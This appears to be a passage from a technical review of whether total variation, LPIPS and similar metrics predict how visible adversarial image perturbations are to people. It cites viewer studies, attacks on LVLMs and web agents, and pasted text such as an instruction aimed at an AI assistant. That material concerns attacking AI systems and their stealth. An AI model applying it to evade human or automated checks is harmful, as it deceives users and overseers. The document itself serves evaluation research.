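If the perturbation budget limits how far each value can move, it also limits the perturbation's TV. When no value can move by more than ε, two neighbouring values in the perturbation can differ by at most 2ε. Each pixel has two such differences, so the anisotropic TV can't exceed 4ε per pixel, which is about 0.031 for a budget of 2/255 and 0.125 for 8/255. A paper that reports more than this must have measured something other than the perturbation, or used a different formula or scale.

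### Three changes to a large image

A grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, shows how badly TV can rank visible changes. The three scores below are the anisotropic TV of the perturbation alone, divided by the number of pixels.

| Perturbation | Total | Average per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount | 0 | 0 |
| A solid black square, 100 by 100 pixels, on white | 400 | 0.0004 |
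| A checkerboard of +1/255 and −1/255 on mid-grey | 15,671 | 0.0157 |

The brightness shift has zero total variation at any strength, as long as no pixel value is clipped, because it changes neighbouring pixels by the same amount.

Chambolle and his co-authors derive that the TV of a flat shape is the length of its outline, multiplied by the height of the step if the shape is fainter. The square's outline measures 400 pixels, and dividing by a million pixels gives a score of 0.0004. The 9,604 pixels inside the edge contribute nothing, even though each has changed from white to black.

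The checkerboard alternates between one code value up and one code value down, so every pair of neighbours differs by 2/255. The image has 1,998,000 such pairs, and the differences add up to 15,671. The checkerboard's average is about 39 times the black square's. Yet the black square is easy to see, while the checkerboard would almost certainly look like plain grey from an ordinary viewing distance, because it uses the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store, in the finest pattern that the pixel grid allows.

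Other versions of TV give different results. With the isotropic form, the checkerboard scores about 28 times as much as the square. With squared differences, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's version with β = 2, the square still scores 0.0004 but the checkerboard drops to 0.00012, which reverses their order. Some programs estimate the difference at a pixel from the neighbours on either side, not the pixel itself. Getreuer warns that these central differences miss structures one pixel wide. In a checkerboard, the neighbours on either side of a pixel are always equal, so the score is zero except possibly at the border.

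TV also depends on units and resolution. The square's TV is 400 as a sum and 0.0004 as an average. In 0–255 code values the average becomes 0.102, and a program that adds up three colour channels would triple any of these numbers. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating every pixel doubles the sum and halves the average, although the picture looks the same at the same physical size.

### Visible changes with low scores

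The simplest visible change that total variation misses is a uniform shift, which changes every pixel by the same amount. Sen's participants could see such a shift on the panda photograph, although its total variation is zero apart from the effect of any pixels already at the limits of black or white.

Large, smooth blobs also score very low. A round smudge on the same large image might be 400 pixels wide, 20 code values darker than its surroundings at the centre, and fade evenly to nothing at the rim. Its average TV would be about 0.00006, or 1/250 of the checkerboard's, but on a white page it would probably look like a stain. Penalising TV may even encourage such patterns, because fine noise raises TV much more than broad patches of colour do.

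TV also depends heavily on whether the changed pixels touch. The black square contains 10,000 pixels. If they were scattered over the page as separate dots, each would have its own outline of 4, for a total of 40,000. The two perturbations have the same norms, but the dots have 100 times the square's TV.

Sen's cat photograph is a rough test of whether what people notice matches TV. People noticed the altered pixels more easily when they were around the cat's eyes than when they were scattered at random. If visibility matched TV, the scattered pixels would have been easier to notice, because at equal strength they would have the higher TV, assuming that many of the pixels around the eyes touched. Position could explain this result, since viewers tend to look at eyes, but TV has no term for position either.

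Legible text is a more serious problem, because a few words can change the meaning of an image. Suppose someone adds 30 black letters to the white page, each with an outline of about 100 pixels. The average TV of this perturbation is 0.003, about a fifth of the checkerboard's score. *MIRAGE* tested an attack called EIA, which pastes text onto a web page. EIA had the lowest TV of all the attacks compared, but its screenshots were picked as the malicious ones in 58 of 60 votes.

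Blurring an image, such as by smoothing the pores out of a face or fading the lettering on a road sign, lowers its TV. A reader who takes lower TV to mean better stealth would therefore rank the blurred image above the clean one. The TV of the perturbation does not have this flaw, because the perturbation includes all the detail that the blur removed.

### Fine noise, plain areas and texture

TV detects fine noise on a plain background. For example, random noise might change each pixel of a flat blue sky by a whole number of code values between −8 and +8. In one colour channel, neighbouring pixels would then differ by about 5.6 code values on average, and the anisotropic TV would rise from zero to 0.044 per pixel. All three ways of reporting TV give the same value for this noise, because the clean sky has zero TV.

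The same noise is much harder to see on gravel because of contrast masking. The TV of the perturbation is still 0.044, since it is calculated without the gravel. The TV of the image, however, hardly changes if neighbouring pixels in the gravel always differ by more than 16 code values. The noise then can't reverse any of these differences, and it widens some and narrows others by about the same amount. The change in TV happens to agree with human vision here, but it would also be close to zero for a clearly visible smudge.

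Some attacks adjust the smoothing to the image's texture. The method in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps a perturbation smooth where the image is flat, but lets it be noisy in textured areas and change sharply across edges. A plain TV penalty would push an attack to remove noise from gravel, where people are unlikely to see it, just as strongly as from sky.

These examples are mostly arithmetic, which can't by itself establish how well TV predicts visibility across real attacks. That would take detection rates from human observers for many perturbations with known TV. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that inconspicuousness is subjective and that measuring it properly requires human studies, which they left for later. Dai and colleagues asked 30 people to pick which of two screenshots looked malicious, but did not test whether the answers were related to TV. Their result for EIA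 is a clear counterexample to the idea that the attack with the lowest TV is the stealthiest, but it doesn't give a general error rate for TV.

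## How well do LPIPS scores match what people notice?

To test whether a metric matches what people notice, researchers have to measure how often people notice many different adversarial perturbations and compare those rates with the metric's scores. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this for LPIPS in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, an early test of the metric on adversarial images.

### A same-or-different test of seven attacks

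The team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and copied the same-or-different test in BAPPS, including its one-second views. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Each of these pairs consisted of a clean ImageNet photograph and a perturbed version of it. The team also included pairs of identical pictures, and participants called only 4.1% of those "different".

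The perturbations came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called "different".

| Attack | What the attack limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The change to each code value | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | The L2 norm of the whole change | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | The change to the frequency components that a JPEG file stores | 6% | 16% | 51% |
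| StAdv | How strongly it warps the picture | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | How far it shifts the colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | The LPIPS distance | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | The LPIPS distance | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The L-infinity limits were 2, 4 and 8 code values, so the large setting is the common budget of 8/255. PPGD and LPA, the team's own attacks, both cap the LPIPS distance at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 but search for a misleading image in different ways.

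The 21 rates average about 25%, whereas participants in the BAPPS test called 72% of distorted pairs different. This study therefore includes far more of the faint changes that matter for claims of stealth.

These rates are hard to reconcile with two statements in the paper. It describes attacks in the same column as similarly perceptible, but the rates in the medium column range from 9% to 42%. It also reports that LPA cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4% while remaining imperceptible, but that test used the medium limit, at which participants called 27% of LPA's pairs different.

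The one-second viewing time probably lowered the rates. The team also made each perturbation against a classifier trained to resist that type of attack, and perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier may look different at the same budget.

### What the correlation of 0.94 covers

For each attack, the team averaged the LPIPS distance over the image pairs, then correlated these averages with the share of pairs that people called different. With AlexNet as the backbone, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect rising linear relationship. An ordinary ResNet-50, a more recent classifier, did almost as well. The paper charts the correlations for L2, SSIM and other networks but doesn't print the values. L2 did worse than LPIPS computed from an untrained network with random filters.

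On BAPPS too, AlexNet with random filters slightly beat L2. Some of LPIPS's advantage over L2 therefore probably comes from comparing small regions at several scales, regardless of what the filters have learned.

L2 is also less reliable when a study mixes different types of attack, because a slight warp can have a large norm and still be hard to see. When the team measured five of the attacks, pixel norms differed enormously between types, while LPIPS distances were comparable. In a study of pixel noise alone, the gap in reliability between L2 and LPIPS might be smaller.

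The distance in this study also differs from the LPIPS that most attack papers report. It omits the fitted channel weights and takes the square root of the total. A limit of 0.5 for PPGD or LPA therefore corresponds to 0.25 in the standard formula with all weights at 1. Taking a square root can change a correlation, so the correlation for the standard score might not be exactly 0.94.

### When the attack and the metric use the same network

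The attacks targeted ResNet-50 classifiers, so AlexNet-based LPIPS measured the perturbations with a different network. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, found that using a different network matters.

Bezirganyan perturbed photographs to fool the classifier VGG-16, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. For comparison, he made decoys by adding perturbations designed for some photographs to other photographs. The decoys had the same kind of noise, but VGG-16 misclassified only 7.2% of them, compared with 99% of the real adversarial images. If LPIPS responds only to what people can see, the two groups should get similar scores.

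With VGG as the LPIPS backbone, the adversarial images scored much higher than the comparison images. Turning one set of scores into the other would require moving each score by 0.181 on average. With AlexNet the figure was only 0.005, and SqueezeNet's results were similar to AlexNet's. An attack on VGG therefore inflates VGG-based LPIPS scores, making the perturbation seem more visible than it is. If two perturbations are equally visible but only one targets VGG, VGG-based LPIPS would probably rate that one as more visible.

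No human viewers took part, so the report assumes that decoys and adversarial images look equally altered. Bezirganyan concedes that noise designed for one photograph may be easier to see on another. If so, the VGG scores are even less accurate, because they were higher for the images with the less visible noise. The report concludes that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing attacks that limit pixel norms with Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness moves across the image and how far. However, only the VGG backbone gave wrong scores for the ordinary pixel attack described here.

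### Changes that people can only just see

Claims of stealth are usually about changes that people rarely notice. A metric can correlate strongly with human judgments over a wide range of visibility and still be useless for changes this subtle.

LPIPS's correlation of 0.94 across the full range of rates doesn't establish that it can tell faint perturbations apart. Of the 21 rates from the seven attacks, twelve lie between 6% and 17%, and the other nine between 25% and 75%. A hypothetical metric that predicted the nine high rates perfectly but gave all twelve low ones the same score, equal to their average, could not distinguish an attack that people notice 6% of the time from one that they notice 17% of the time. Yet its correlation with the 21 rates would be 0.99, because the differences among the low rates make up only about 2% of the total variance. LPIPS may well be better than this metric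 at the faint end.

Varying an attack's strength also makes it easier for a metric to match what people notice. Every attack in the table became more noticeable from small to medium and from medium to large. Any distance that grows with an attack's strength would put these three settings in the right order, as L2 does.

The correlation also compares averages, whereas a reader may want to judge one image. Suppose people notice an attack in 10% of pairs. Each image might have a 10% chance of being noticed, or everyone might notice the attack in one image out of ten and no one in the rest. In the second case, LPIPS could match the average without identifying the conspicuous image.

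PPGD and LPA give a more direct test, because they limit LPIPS itself. With the limit at 0.5, participants called 9% of PPGD's pairs different and 27% of LPA's. After correcting for the 4.1% false-alarm rate, they noticed the change in about 5% and 24% of pairs. PPGD may have stopped further below the limit, which would explain some of the gap. Still, knowing only that the LPIPS distance is at most 0.5 is not enough to predict whether people will notice the change in about 5% of pairs or 24%.

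### Detection rates at 8/255 and 16/255

The attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* is called M-Attack-V2. For its first viewer study, in which people labelled single images "perturbed" or "clean", the paper also reports how often they recognised the clean ones:

| Budget | Perturbed images labelled "perturbed" | Clean images labelled "clean" | All images labelled correctly |
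|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 60.3% |

Half of the images were clean, so the last column is the average of the other two, and guessing would score 50%. The paper stresses that participants judged 58% of the images perturbed at 16/255 to be clean. But they were cautious about answering "perturbed", and did so for only 2% of the clean images. People readier to give that answer would have caught more of the perturbed images but also mislabeled more of the clean ones.

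At 8/255, participants labelled 6.9% of the clean images "perturbed". If they mislabelled images at the same rate when they couldn't see a perturbation, they saw it in about 22% of the altered images. The test with pairs of face photographs gave roughly the same figure at this budget. Applying the same correction to the L-infinity attack in the seven-attack study gives about 36%. These studies used different attacks, pictures and tasks, so the match between the first two may be luck, but all three suggest that perturbations at 8/255 are sometimes visible.

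In the second study, ten participants were shown 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and each picked the 20 that looked most perturbed to them. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were. The table compares their choices with the average L2 norm the paper reports for each attack.

| Attack | Share of its images picked | Average L2 norm |
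|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |

Because participants had to pick half of the images, the shares only rank the attacks. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with a subtler attack whose images people picked half the time, the shares for the other three attacks would have risen by about 11 points on average, even though their images were the same.

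Even the ranking is only partly clear. AnyAttack was clearly the most conspicuous, although SSA-CWA had a slightly larger L2 norm. The two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is too small to rank them, because the shares varied by 8 to 10 points around their averages. Neither viewer study compared people's answers with LPIPS, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the metric. They do provide human detection rates and rankings, which a low LPIPS score alone doesn't.

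### Evidence from attacks without a pixel budget

Fazlija and colleagues consider automated metrics poor predictors of human perception, citing a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues. They reviewed papers on attacks that don't limit a pixel norm, and found that many don't check image quality at all and others report only automated metrics. They argue that none of the papers that used human raters measured imperceptibility adequately. These papers often didn't check whether participants were paying attention or calculate how many participants they needed.

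Fazlija and colleagues didn't test small pixel changes, so their results don't show how well LPIPS handles these. Their colour results fit the earlier study. None of the three colour attacks they tested produced images that passed as unmodified, and ReColorAdv was the most noticeable of the seven attacks at the medium and large settings.

They also published about 7,000 adversarial images, the original photographs and more than 34,000 human ratings. Researchers could use these to compute LPIPS for each image and compare it with that image's ratings. However, the raters never saw the originals, so a recoloured car could look natural to them and still get a high LPIPS score.

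### Is there an LPIPS value below which changes are invisible?

LPIPS would be much easier to use if there were a cut-off below which a paper could claim stealth. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 adversarial images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. They measured how far the images differ from their clean versions, but did not make such a claim. SSIM is 1 for identical images, so lower values mean more distortion.

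| Budget | Mean LPIPS | Standard deviation of LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The paper states that "we do not describe the RAID perturbations as imperceptible". According to the paper, a lower LPIPS score supports a claim of less measured distortion, but does not show that people can't see the change or that it lies below a visibility threshold. This position is sensible even at 8/255, where the average LPIPS score of 0.09 might look reassuring.

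Average LPIPS scores also call for caution because scores vary widely among images perturbed with the same budget. At 8/255, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average of 0.09. An image that scores 0.16 would be one standard deviation above the average at 8/255 and well within the normal range at 16/255. Reporting only the average can therefore obscure the images most likely to give an attack away.

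Detection rates from the seven-attack study can't reliably show how often people would notice the RAID images, because the attacks, photographs and LPIPS weights may all differ. Taking the square root of RAID's score of 0.09 gives 0.3, which is roughly on that study's scale. This is slightly above the smallest limit for PPGD and LPA, where participants called 7% and 14% of pairs different, which suggests that people would rarely notice the RAID images. But RAID's budget at that score is 8/255, and participants in the same study called 39% of pairs different when an L-infinity attack had that budget, which suggests that people would notice the images quite often.

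Even within one study, the cut-off depends on the attack. If we set it where people call about a quarter of pairs different, it falls at a limit of 1 for PPGD and slightly under 0.5 for LPA. In the standard formula, which doesn't take the square root, these would be about 1 and 0.25. A cut-off based on PPGD would therefore allow LPA perturbations that people notice in nearly half of pairs.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi define a perceptibility threshold as the distance below which people can't tell two images apart, and they note that it may depend on the image. This distance is the true perceptual distance, meaning how different the images look to people, which they approximate with LPIPS. Even if LPIPS matched that distance well on average, a cut-off that suits gravel could be too high for a clear sky.

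Fazlija and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their threshold, the 0.2-point margin, on human ratings. They compare an attack's images with unmodified images from the same source, because ImageNet images are often old, badly lit or low in resolution, and people may find even the unmodified ones odd. Researchers who use this threshold have to recruit raters for each new attack, but they don't have to assume that a given LPIPS value means the same thing for every attack and image.

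## In what ways can LPIPS mislead?

Even if researchers agreed on a cut-off for LPIPS, a conspicuous change could score below it in a large enough image. LPIPS averages differences over every position in a layer, so unchanged areas lower the score.

### Small changes in large images

LPIPS averages distances over the whole image, so a strong change to a small area can get a low score. Suppose an attack alters a 300 by 300 pixel square in a 1280 by 720 screenshot, or 9.8% of the pixels. If the LPIPS distance within the square is 0.60 and nothing else changes, the whole screenshot scores about 0.06. The RAID images averaged 0.09 at their smallest budget, 8/255, and 0.40 at their largest, 32/255. Assuming the same LPIPS settings, the screenshot would score lower than the average for RAID's faintest perturbations, even though the square alone would score higher than the average for its strongest.

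The same square looks even better on a bigger screen:

| Screenshot | Share covered by the square | LPIPS of the whole screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1280 by 720 | 9.8% | about 0.06 |
| 1920 by 1080 | 4.3% | about 0.03 |
| 3840 by 2160 | 1.1% | about 0.007 |

These figures are approximate because features just outside the square change too. In AlexNet's fifth layer, each feature vector depends on a patch of 163 by 163 pixels, so vectors up to 81 pixels outside the square can change. In the smallest screenshot, that could affect about 23% of the layer's positions instead of 9.8%. Many of those patches overlap the square only slightly, so the true score is probably somewhat above 0.06 but far below 0.60.

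The remedy is to crop both images to the altered region and report LPIPS for the crop as well as for the whole image. The crop has to be tight, because a box of 600 by 600 pixels around the same square would lower the score to about 0.15.

A map of local scores doesn't depend on anyone's choice of box. Authors can make one by skipping LPIPS's averaging over positions, enlarging each layer's grid of differences to the size of the image, and adding the grids. The map shows where the change is, and papers can report the highest local score next to the average.

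### Tiny changes that reverse LPIPS

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and small perturbations can mislead it much as they mislead a classifier. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested this on 12,227 sets of patches from BAPPS where all the human judges had picked the same distorted patch as closer to the original. They altered that patch slightly, trying to make a metric give it a larger distance from the original than the other distorted patch.

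They used three attacks. FGSM, the one-step method behind the panda example, changed each pixel value by up to about 6 code values. PGD took up to 30 smaller steps and stayed within about 4 code values. The one-pixel attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's output. The table shows the share of judgements each attack reversed, counting only sets where the metric had at first agreed with people. DISTS is another metric that compares network features.

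| Metric | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| L2 | 39% | 24% | 43% |

Before the attacks, LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did, but it was much easier to fool. LPIPS can be fooled on larger images too. The BAPPS patches were 64 pixels wide, but on a separate set of images 768 pixels wide, PGD reversed 99.7% of the correct judgements made by AlexNet-based LPIPS.

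Ghildyal and Liu call the perturbations imperceptible based on their own inspection and a low root-mean-square change, but they did not test this on viewers. For PGD against AlexNet-based LPIPS, that change averaged 1.3 code values, which most people would probably miss. The claim is more doubtful for the one-pixel attack. In their example, the root-mean-square change is 1.38. If all of that comes from a single pixel in a 64 by 64 patch, the pixel's three colour values changed by roughly 88 each, and a viewer might well notice the dot.

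All these reversals raise LPIPS, which makes an attack look more visible than it is. An attack would falsely appear stealthy if LPIPS were too low, and Ghildyal and Liu tested for that too. They applied PGD to the patch that people had unanimously judged less similar to the reference, and in 59.9% of sets its LPIPS distance fell below that of the other patch. The average change was again about 1.3 code values.

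The experiment shows that LPIPS can rank a visibly worse image first if someone has tuned the image for that purpose. Such a reversal is easy when the two patches start with similar scores, and the experiment doesn't establish that an attacker can bring the score of any visible change close to zero.

### Metrics trained to resist attack

The usual defence for a classifier is adversarial training, or training on perturbed images. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) applied this to LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*. They kept AlexNet fixed and refitted only the channel weights, while an attack perturbed one of the two distorted patches in each training example.

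On clean patches, R-LPIPS agreed with people almost as often as LPIPS did (69.2% against 69.8%, averaged over the six kinds of distortion). An attack on one patch with a budget of 8/255 reduced agreement to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS, so R-LPIPS recovered about a quarter of the loss. On colourised photographs, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under that attack. The attack was probably mild, since Ghildyal and Liu did far more damage to LPIPS with changes of about 4 code values.

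Ghazanfari and colleagues also perturbed photographs to shift the network's features, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Nearly all the results scored above 0.5 on LPIPS and far lower on R-LPIPS. They count this as a success for R-LPIPS because they consider the changes nearly imperceptible, but they didn't test that on viewers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 13/255. In the seven-attack study, participants called 39% of pairs different at 8/255. LPIPS may exaggerate these changes, but a metric that gives them very low scores could make a visible attack seem stealthy.

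The paper treats an LPIPS distance of 0.5 as the threshold above which people can see a difference, citing Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi. But they measured distance on a different scale, and at a limit of 0.5 on that scale, people judged only 9% of the image pairs made with PPGD to be different.

Recent work has made similarity metrics much more robust, but mostly for purposes other than measuring how visible a perturbation is. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to keep its output stable under perturbations of up to 4/255. They then compared images by that output. They tested this metric on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a set of human choices about whether images share things like pose, colour and number of objects.

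For one version of CLIP, agreement with people on NIGHTS rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on clean images and from 0% to 71.8% under attack. On BAPPS, the robust version scored 74.1% on clean images but 20.3% under attack. Guessing would score 50%, so the attack still made it disagree with people on most comparisons. The other robust models that Croce and colleagues compared on BAPPS scored between 14% and 24% under the same attack.

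BAPPS is closer to a test of stealth than NIGHTS is, because it covers noise, blur and similar damage to a single picture. NIGHTS is closer to the task of finding copies of a banned image, where small changes should not affect the metric. Judging stealth requires a metric that registers a small change whenever people can see it, and better scores on NIGHTS don't show that a metric does this. Croce and colleagues also criticise R-LPIPS for losing accuracy on clean images, but they measured that loss on NIGHTS.

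### When the attack minimises LPIPS

An attack that never uses LPIPS has no particular tendency to exploit its weak points. An attack that minimises LPIPS does. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, search for the perturbed image *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,D(x,x') + f(x')$$

*D* is LPIPS with VGG as the backbone. The term *f* measures how far the classifier is from making the intended error and reaches zero once the classifier makes it. The weight λ balances *D* and *f*.

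Wang and colleagues say that this produces "much larger perturbations" than an attack that minimises the L2 norm, but that the changes remain invisible. Another version of their attack has a perturbation budget of 0.4, which would be 102 code values if pixels run from 0 to 1, or about 23 if the limit applies after the rescaling that their classifiers use. Both are well above the common limit of 16/255. They support the claim of invisibility with a handful of example pictures and did not test it on viewers.

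When an attack searches for perturbations with low LPIPS, a low score mostly confirms that the search worked. Many different perturbations will fool a given classifier, and the search picks one with a low score. Some low-scoring perturbations are hard to see, while others are visible but mostly change features that LPIPS gives little weight. The search can return either kind because both score low.

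Wang and colleagues noticed that their perturbations resemble changes in lighting and contrast. They think this is because VGG has learned what natural scenes look like, but it may instead be because LPIPS scales every feature vector to length 1. Raising the contrast of an area strengthens many features at once, and the scaling largely cancels such changes. The attack could therefore make them with little increase in LPIPS, whether or not a viewer would notice them.

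The viewer data on PPGD and LPA also support this, since people noticed LPA's changes far more often than PPGD's under the same cap on LPIPS. Demiguise uses LPIPS to craft its perturbations, so their LPIPS scores can't settle whether people would notice them, though none of this evidence proves that people would.

Readers should therefore check which measures appear in an attack's objective and look for evidence that doesn't come from those measures. LPIPS with a different backbone isn't an independent enough check. Ghildyal and Liu built 2,726 perturbed patches that fooled AlexNet-based LPIPS, using a slight warp followed by 20 steps of PGD, and tested other metrics on them. The patches reversed 43% of the correct judgements of VGG-based LPIPS and 33% of those of DISTS, but only 12% of those of L2. A pixel measure is a cruder guide to perception but is less likely to share the error, and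 a test on human viewers is better than either kind of metric.

### Invisible changes with high scores

Bezirganyan's experiment suggests that LPIPS also overstates how visible a perturbation is when the attack and the metric both use VGG. One fix is to use a backbone unrelated to the target, but this works less well if the perturbation is strong enough to affect other networks too. When Ghildyal and Liu ran 20 steps of PGD against AlexNet-based LPIPS, the resulting images also reversed 35% of the correct judgements of VGG-based LPIPS, 26% of those of the SqueezeNet version and 8% of those of L2. These images came from an attack on the metric itself, so an ordinary attack on a classifier may transfer less to other networks.

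Any study can use decoys like Bezirganyan's, which carry perturbations designed for other photographs, as a control. If the real adversarial image has a much higher LPIPS score than a decoy with the same amount of noise, the excess probably comes from the network rather than from anything a person could see.

### Screens, rooms and viewing distance

LPIPS computes its score from the pixel values of two images, so the score is the same whether someone views them on a dim phone in sunlight or on a bright monitor in a dark room. But the same pixel value produces different amounts of light on different screens, and reflections from a lamp can wash out detail in dark areas.

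Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, checked 34 metrics against what vision scientists know about the eye. Most of the metrics had no setting for the display, so the team had to assume a peak brightness of 100 candelas per square metre, typical of a desktop monitor, and about 60 pixels per degree of the viewer's visual field.

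The LPIPS score doesn't change with viewing distance, but the visibility of a perturbation does. The eye is most sensitive to patterns that repeat two to four times per degree of visual angle. At 60 pixels per degree, those are stripes that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. If the viewer moves twice as far away, the most visible stripes are the ones that repeat every 30 to 60 pixels.

The team also added faint striped patches to backgrounds of plain grey, stronger stripes and random noise. They measured how closely each metric's output tracked how visible the patch was to an average person. A score of 1 is perfect. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the L2 norm rewritten on a logarithmic scale, and the last two metrics in the table are models of human vision.

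| Metric | Plain background | Striped background | Noisy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

LPIPS captures contrast masking well, so it has an advantage over pixel norms when a change lies on texture. On a plain background, it does slightly worse than PSNR. This is a problem for judging stealth because people notice faint changes most easily on plain areas such as clear skies and white web pages. The test used artificial stripes, and adversarial perturbations may behave differently.

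ColorVideoVDP, HDR-VDP and FLIP accept images in physical units, so researchers can specify the screen and the viewing distance. HDR-VDP-3 did well on all three backgrounds. The comparison somewhat favors the two vision models, because their developers had calibrated them on similar patterns, and ColorVideoVDP contains the same model of the eye that Hammou and colleagues used as their standard for plain backgrounds. Even so, researchers who claim that a change is invisible on an ordinary monitor could report one of these scores and the screen they assumed.

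### Text that looks out of place

LPIPS compares image features, so it doesn't measure what added text means. Suppose an attack adds a line of text, 400 by 20 pixels, to the 1280 by 720 screenshot. The text covers 0.9% of the pixels, so a local LPIPS of 0.60 averages out to about 0.005 over the whole image. A polite "Click here to continue" and an odd instruction addressed to an AI assistant could get nearly the same score if they use the same font and take up the same space, even though a reader would react to them very differently.

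A local score avoids the averaging problem, but it can only show that the strip changed a great deal, which is true of both sentences. Total variation has the same limitation, as the pasted text in *MIRAGE* showed. A high LPIPS score also doesn't prove that the text looks suspicious, since a new advertisement can change a large part of a web page without surprising anyone. Only people who read the page in context can judge whether the text looks suspicious, preferably without knowing that something may be wrong with the page.

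### One set of images, three rankings

Papers often report several metrics, which helps when the metrics agree, but those in *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) disagree. The paper's method perturbs a photograph of a person so that AI video generators can't animate it convincingly. The paper compares this method with five earlier image-protection methods, all with a budget of 16/255. Higher is better for SSIM and PSNR, and lower is better for LPIPS.

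| Method | SSIM | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS (−) | 0.86 | 0.192 | 33.7 |
| VGMShield | 0.84 | 0.191 | 33.2 |
| AdvDM | 0.84 | 0.205 | 32.6 |
| SDS (+) | 0.84 | 0.206 | 32.5 |
| MIST | 0.82 | 0.271 | 31.4 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.80 | 0.200 | 32.2 |

Anti-I2V ranks third of the six methods on LPIPS, but fifth on PSNR and last on SSIM. A paper that reported only LPIPS could therefore call it one of the subtler methods, even though it is the crudest by SSIM. Small changes in the scores could also reorder the LPIPS ranking, because five of the six lie between 0.191 and 0.206, and only MIST is a clear outlier.

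Vu and colleagues attribute their method's low SSIM and PSNR to its use of colour. The method adds part of its perturbation to two colour channels and leaves lightness unchanged, and they argue that people notice this less than pixel-based metrics suggest. They may be right, but they did not test this with viewers. The viewer results for ReColorAdv, which also shifts colours, give some reason for doubt.

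Blur could also explain part of the result. As printed, the algorithm keeps only the coarsest quarter of the picture's frequency components, then limits how far each pixel may move from the original. This would soften fine detail, and according to Hammou and colleagues, SSIM is especially sensitive to fine detail.

Vu and colleagues include LPIPS in the objective, and the sign in the printed formula rewards a larger distance. If the code matches the formula, the search pushed LPIPS up, and the reported 0.200 may overstate how visible the changes are. If the sign is a misprint, the search pushed LPIPS down, and the score may understate their visibility.

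A majority vote among the three metrics wouldn't resolve this, because SSIM and PSNR both penalise loss of fine detail and can therefore both be wrong about what people see. The images on which the metrics disagree are the ones to show viewers first. Comparing Anti-I2V directly with AdvDM would be a good start, because LPIPS rates Anti-I2V slightly better while SSIM and PSNR rate AdvDM better.

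## Are changes to dark pixels harder to see?

Some attacks use a dark-pixel mask, which allows changes only in the darkest pixels of a region, because people see poorly in the dark. People may still notice a change to a dark pixel, because a change of one code value alters the light by a much larger percentage in dark tones than in bright ones. Whether they notice depends on the screen, the light in the room and how fine the pattern is.

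### Weber's law and dim light

Luminance is the light that a display emits, weighted for the eye's sensitivity and measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Under Weber's law, the smallest visible change in luminance, Δ*L*, is a fixed fraction of the background luminance *L*:

$$\frac{\Delta L}{L} = k$$

If *k* is 1%, people can see a change of 1 cd/m² on a background of 100 cd/m², and a change of 0.01 cd/m² on a background of 1 cd/m².

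Weber's law fails in dim light, partly because photons reach the eye at random. If a patch sends the eye 10,000 photons on average, the number varies by about 100, or 1%, from one moment to the next. If it sends 100, the number varies by about 10, or 10%, which can hide a small change. In this range, called the DeVries-Rose region, the smallest visible change grows with the square root of luminance. In even dimmer light, noise within the eye sets the limit. If a background becomes a hundred times darker, the smallest visible change becomes a hundred times smaller under Weber's law, ten times smaller in the DeVries-Rose region, and no smaller in the dimmest light.

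Kaspiris-Rousellis, Fernandez-Alonso and Read, in *Extending the Human Foveal Spatial Contrast Sensitivity Function to High Luminance Range*, compared this account with measurements from more than a dozen studies. They found gradual transitions rather than sharp boundaries. Finer patterns also need more light before Weber's law applies. By their estimates, a pattern twice as fine needs roughly three times as much light.

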